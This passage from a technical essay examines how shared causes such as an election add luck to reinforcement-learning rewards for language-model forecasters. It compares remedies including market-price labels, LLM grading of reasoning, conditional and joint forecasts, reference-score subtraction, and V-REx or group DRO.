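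A model trained only on prices also learns the market's mistakes, and training penalises it for forecasting better than the market. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using prices together with outcomes. One option is to put the price in the prompt and base the reward on the outcome. This keeps the reward proper and lets the model learn when to disagree with the market, but the reward again depends partly on luck. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) reports that giving models the price as a starting point improved calibration without any training.

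Lee and colleagues suggest using later prices as labels for questions that haven't resolved. The date of the price determines which events the label reflects. For a question asked in September, an October price would still exclude the election result, while a December price would include it. If there is no market, they suggest using a model's own later forecast, made when more news is available.

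Price histories would also let a trainer remove only the shared part of a surprise. If a question's price jumps by J on election night, replacing the label y with y − J removes the election's effect. The new label has the same expected value as y as long as price changes average zero. In the shared-coin example, heads raises every price from 1/2 to 2/3, so a Yes label becomes 5/6, a No label becomes −1/6, and the labels average 1/2 again. None of the training methods described so far does this, and it works only for questions that have prices.

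### Grading the reasoning

Chai and colleagues score forecasters' research without using outcomes. A language model, GLM-5.2, grades each stage of the research on its searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and notes. The grade ranges from 0 to 1, with −1 for serious faults such as made-up facts. The model isn't given the outcome, so it can't reward a forecast for being lucky.

They first taught a 35-billion-parameter model to take structured notes, then trained it on these grades with either GRPO or PPO, another reinforcement learning method. On 229 ForecastBench questions, the Brier score improved from 0.192 to 0.176 with GRPO and to 0.151 with PPO. On 126 Polymarket questions, it improved from 0.162 to 0.160 with GRPO and to 0.147 with PPO. The Polymarket questions cover only six days, so shared causes could explain part of these differences.

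This reward isn't a proper scoring rule, because the true probability may not get the highest grade. Chai and colleagues prove that grades can reduce noise without changing the expected update, but only if each grade equals the expected final reward. A judge that overestimates one candidate would break this assumption on hundreds of questions at once.

### Conditional questions

Paleka and colleagues point out that a good forecaster in September 2024 would estimate each policy's chances under a Republican win and under a Democratic win, then average the two. A trainer can score these parts separately. The model forecasts who will win the election and gives two forecasts for each policy question, one for each possible winner. After the election, the trainer scores the forecast of the winner once. For each policy question, the trainer scores only the forecast that assumed the actual winner.

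A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition wasn't met, because nobody knows what would have happened if it had been. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues allow conditional questions to resolve as "None" for this reason. With GRPO, every rollout on a question that resolved this way would get the same reward, so all the advantages would be zero and the question would not change the model.

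Weights that depend on outcomes usually distort forecasts, but this use of the election result doesn't. If a is the forecast that assumes heads and S is a proper scoring rule, the expected reward is

P(heads) · E[S(a, y) | heads]

The first factor doesn't depend on a, so the best forecast is the true probability of Yes given heads. But the trainer has to choose the conditions before looking at the results.

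In the shared-coin example, conditional scoring reduces the standard deviation of the average surprise from 0.168 to 0.024, because the 400 questions are independent once the coin's result is known. Luck in the coin flip affects only the score for the forecast of the coin itself.

Forecasts for the branch that didn't happen are still a problem. Suppose the coin lands heads and training correctly moves the heads forecasts to 2/3. If the model doesn't distinguish well between the two conditions, its tails forecasts may also rise to 2/3. The average is then also 2/3, the same as a lucky bet on heads. Training on many elections would help, since each side would win some of them.

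The trainer also has to know the shared causes in advance, and any unforeseen causes would still link the questions. Ten yes/no causes produce 1,024 possible combinations, only one of which happens.

None of the training methods described so far uses conditional questions. Older models, at least, were bad at them. Paleka and colleagues tested whether o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave compatible probabilities for one event, a second event given the first, and both together. It failed in 41% to 70% of cases, depending on the questions and the measure.

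### Joint forecasts

A joint forecast gives a probability to every possible combination of answers, so it can represent dependence between questions without naming the cause. In the shared-coin example, let H(y) be the probability of a complete list of answers y if the coin landed heads, and T(y) its probability if the coin landed tails. An honest joint forecast is

P(y) = ½H(y) + ½T(y)

This is at least ½H(y), so

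log P(y) ≥ log H(y) − log 2

A forecaster who bets on heads has a log score of log H(y). The honest joint forecaster therefore trails by at most log 2, or 0.69, in total, regardless of the answers or the number of questions. An honest forecaster would lose the same amount to this bettor on a single question about the coin. For a bet on a scenario with prior probability w, the limit is log(1/w), which is 0.51 when w is 60% and 2.3 when w is 10%.

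A forecaster who gives a separate probability of 1/2 for each question has no such protection. If the coin lands heads, the lucky bettor gains an average of 0.057 per question. The table shows the lucky bettor's expected total lead.

| Number of questions | Lead over an honest joint forecast | Lead over separate forecasts of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 5.7 |
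| 1,000 | 0.69 | 57 |

If the coin lands tails instead, the bettor on heads falls about 230 behind the joint forecast over 1,000 questions.

The chain rule of probability explains why the lead stops growing:

log P(y₁, …, yₙ) = log P(y₁) + log P(y₂ | y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The joint forecast gives the first question a 1/2 probability of Yes. If that question resolves Yes, the probability for the second is 5/9. After seven Yes answers and three No answers, the probability of heads is 94%, and the probability of Yes on the next question is 0.65. These conditional probabilities are part of the original forecast, so the forecaster needs no hindsight. After a few dozen questions, they are almost as good as the lucky bettor's forecasts, and the gap barely grows.

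A trainer can also use the chain rule to train on joint forecasts, by asking the questions one after another and adding each answer to the prompt before asking the next. The log scores then add up to the log score of a joint forecast. Each surprise is the difference between an outcome and its probability given all the earlier answers, so the surprises are uncorrelated. The outcome noise in the gradients is also uncorrelated, as long as the model's weights stay fixed during the sequence.

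However, most of this training would teach the model to forecast when it already knows the answers to related questions, and users rarely know those answers. The trainer would also have to choose the order without looking at the outcomes. None of the training methods described so far scores joint forecasts, and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) also scores each question separately.

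Asking a model directly for a joint forecast is harder, because ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers and 400 questions have more than 10¹²⁰. The model could instead describe a few scenarios and give a probability for each scenario and for each question within it, but these probabilities would have to be consistent with one another.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested whether language models' probabilities are consistent with one another. They measured the profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee against a model's forecasts. This profit is zero only if a single probability distribution fits all the forecasts. For 14 events about one stock's next-day return, it ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent of 15 models, to 0.20 for the least coherent.

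Andrews and Sarkar then gave GPT-OSS-120B data on two stocks and asked it about each separately and about both together. Adding the joint events raised the profit by 0.0024, more than the model's original profit of 0.0021 for one stock. Extra events cannot lower this measure, so some increase was likely. But when they kept the number of events fixed, events with more logical links still produced less coherent forecasts.

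*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that checking pairs of forecasts isn't enough. For example, suppose a model gives each of three events a 50% chance and gives a 100% chance that any two of them will resolve differently. Each pair of forecasts is possible, but all three together are not, because at least two of the three yes/no answers must match.

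*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* comes closest to training on joint forecasts. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model to read the forecasts and reasoning for a group of logically related questions and then revise each forecast. This improved the Brier score on ForecastBench by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. Without the reasoning, the improvement was 2.7%. A model without this training made the forecasts perfectly consistent when it revised them, but 4% less accurate.

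These results suggest that a model can use related questions to improve its forecasts. They don't test the protection against lucky bets, because the reward combined Brier scores for separate questions with penalties for inconsistency. The original forecasts on two questions that depend on the same election can also be perfectly consistent even if both bet on the same winner.

### Subtracting a reference score

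A trainer can reward the model for beating a reference forecaster, such as the market. The reward is S(p, y) − S(r, y), where r is the reference forecast. It stays proper because the model can't affect the second term.

Subtracting a reference forecast's score from the model's score has no effect in GRPO, because all rollouts on a question have the same reference score and subtracting the group mean removes it. It also doesn't affect comparisons between checkpoints on the same questions. In other training methods it can reduce noise, but it still rewards a model for favoring the eventual election winner more than the reference did. Under the Brier score, the remaining effect of luck grows with the distance between the model's forecast and the reference.

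Paleka and colleagues propose using the margin over the human crowd in benchmarks. Chai and colleagues report a similar figure for their Polymarket test, where their best model's Brier score of 0.147 was worse than the market's 0.134, but they didn't use this figure as a reward.

Dividing by the reference score is a mistake. If the reference forecast is 0.8, its Brier score is 0.04 after a Yes and 0.64 after a No, so the division gives Yes outcomes 16 times as much weight as No outcomes. For an event with a true probability of 80%, the best expected score then comes from a forecast of about 98%.

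### Comparing periods

A lucky bet tends to do well in one period and badly in another, which suggests rewarding consistent results. V-REx, which David Krueger and colleagues developed for models that must work under changing conditions, penalises differences in loss between groups of data. If the groups are periods, the trainer minimises the average loss plus a constant λ times the variance of the loss between periods. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimises the loss in the worst period.

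Two hypothetical datasets show the benefits and drawbacks. In the first, all the questions in a period share one coin flip, and the flips for the three periods come up heads twice and tails once. In the second, every event has a 90% chance of happening in an easy period and a 50% chance in a hard one. The table gives the forecasts that minimise each objective under the Brier score when each period has many questions.

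| Objective | Three coins (honest forecast 0.50) | Easy period (honest forecast 0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| V-REx with λ = 10 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Group DRO | 0.50 | Anything from 0.50 to 1 |

Both methods reduce the bias towards heads, but neither keeps the reward proper. V-REx makes the easy forecasts worse because this brings the two periods' losses closer together. Group DRO puts no weight on the easy forecasts as long as their loss stays below the hard period's, and it doesn't account for how often each kind of period occurs. If heads comes up 80% of the time, the honest forecast is 0.60, but group DRO still gives 0.50 once the data contain both results.

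Subtracting a reference score helps here because it adjusts for how hard each period was. With an accurate reference, both methods give 0.90 in the easy period. But the subtraction also pulls their forecasts towards the reference when the reference is wrong. In the three-coin example, group DRO would match any reference forecast between 1/3 and 2/3.

None of the training methods described so far uses V-REx or group DRO, and current datasets cover too few periods for either to help much. If all three coins landed heads, both methods would choose 2/3, the same as minimizing the average loss. Chandak and colleagues' questions cover about five quarters and one US presidential election. With five periods and normally distributed losses, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of the loss between periods would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

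Using months instead of quarters would create more groups, but outcomes in neighbouring months share many causes. The worst period may also just be the one with the biggest surprise. Group DRO would then give that surprise extra weight and push the policy towards forecasts that would have predicted it.
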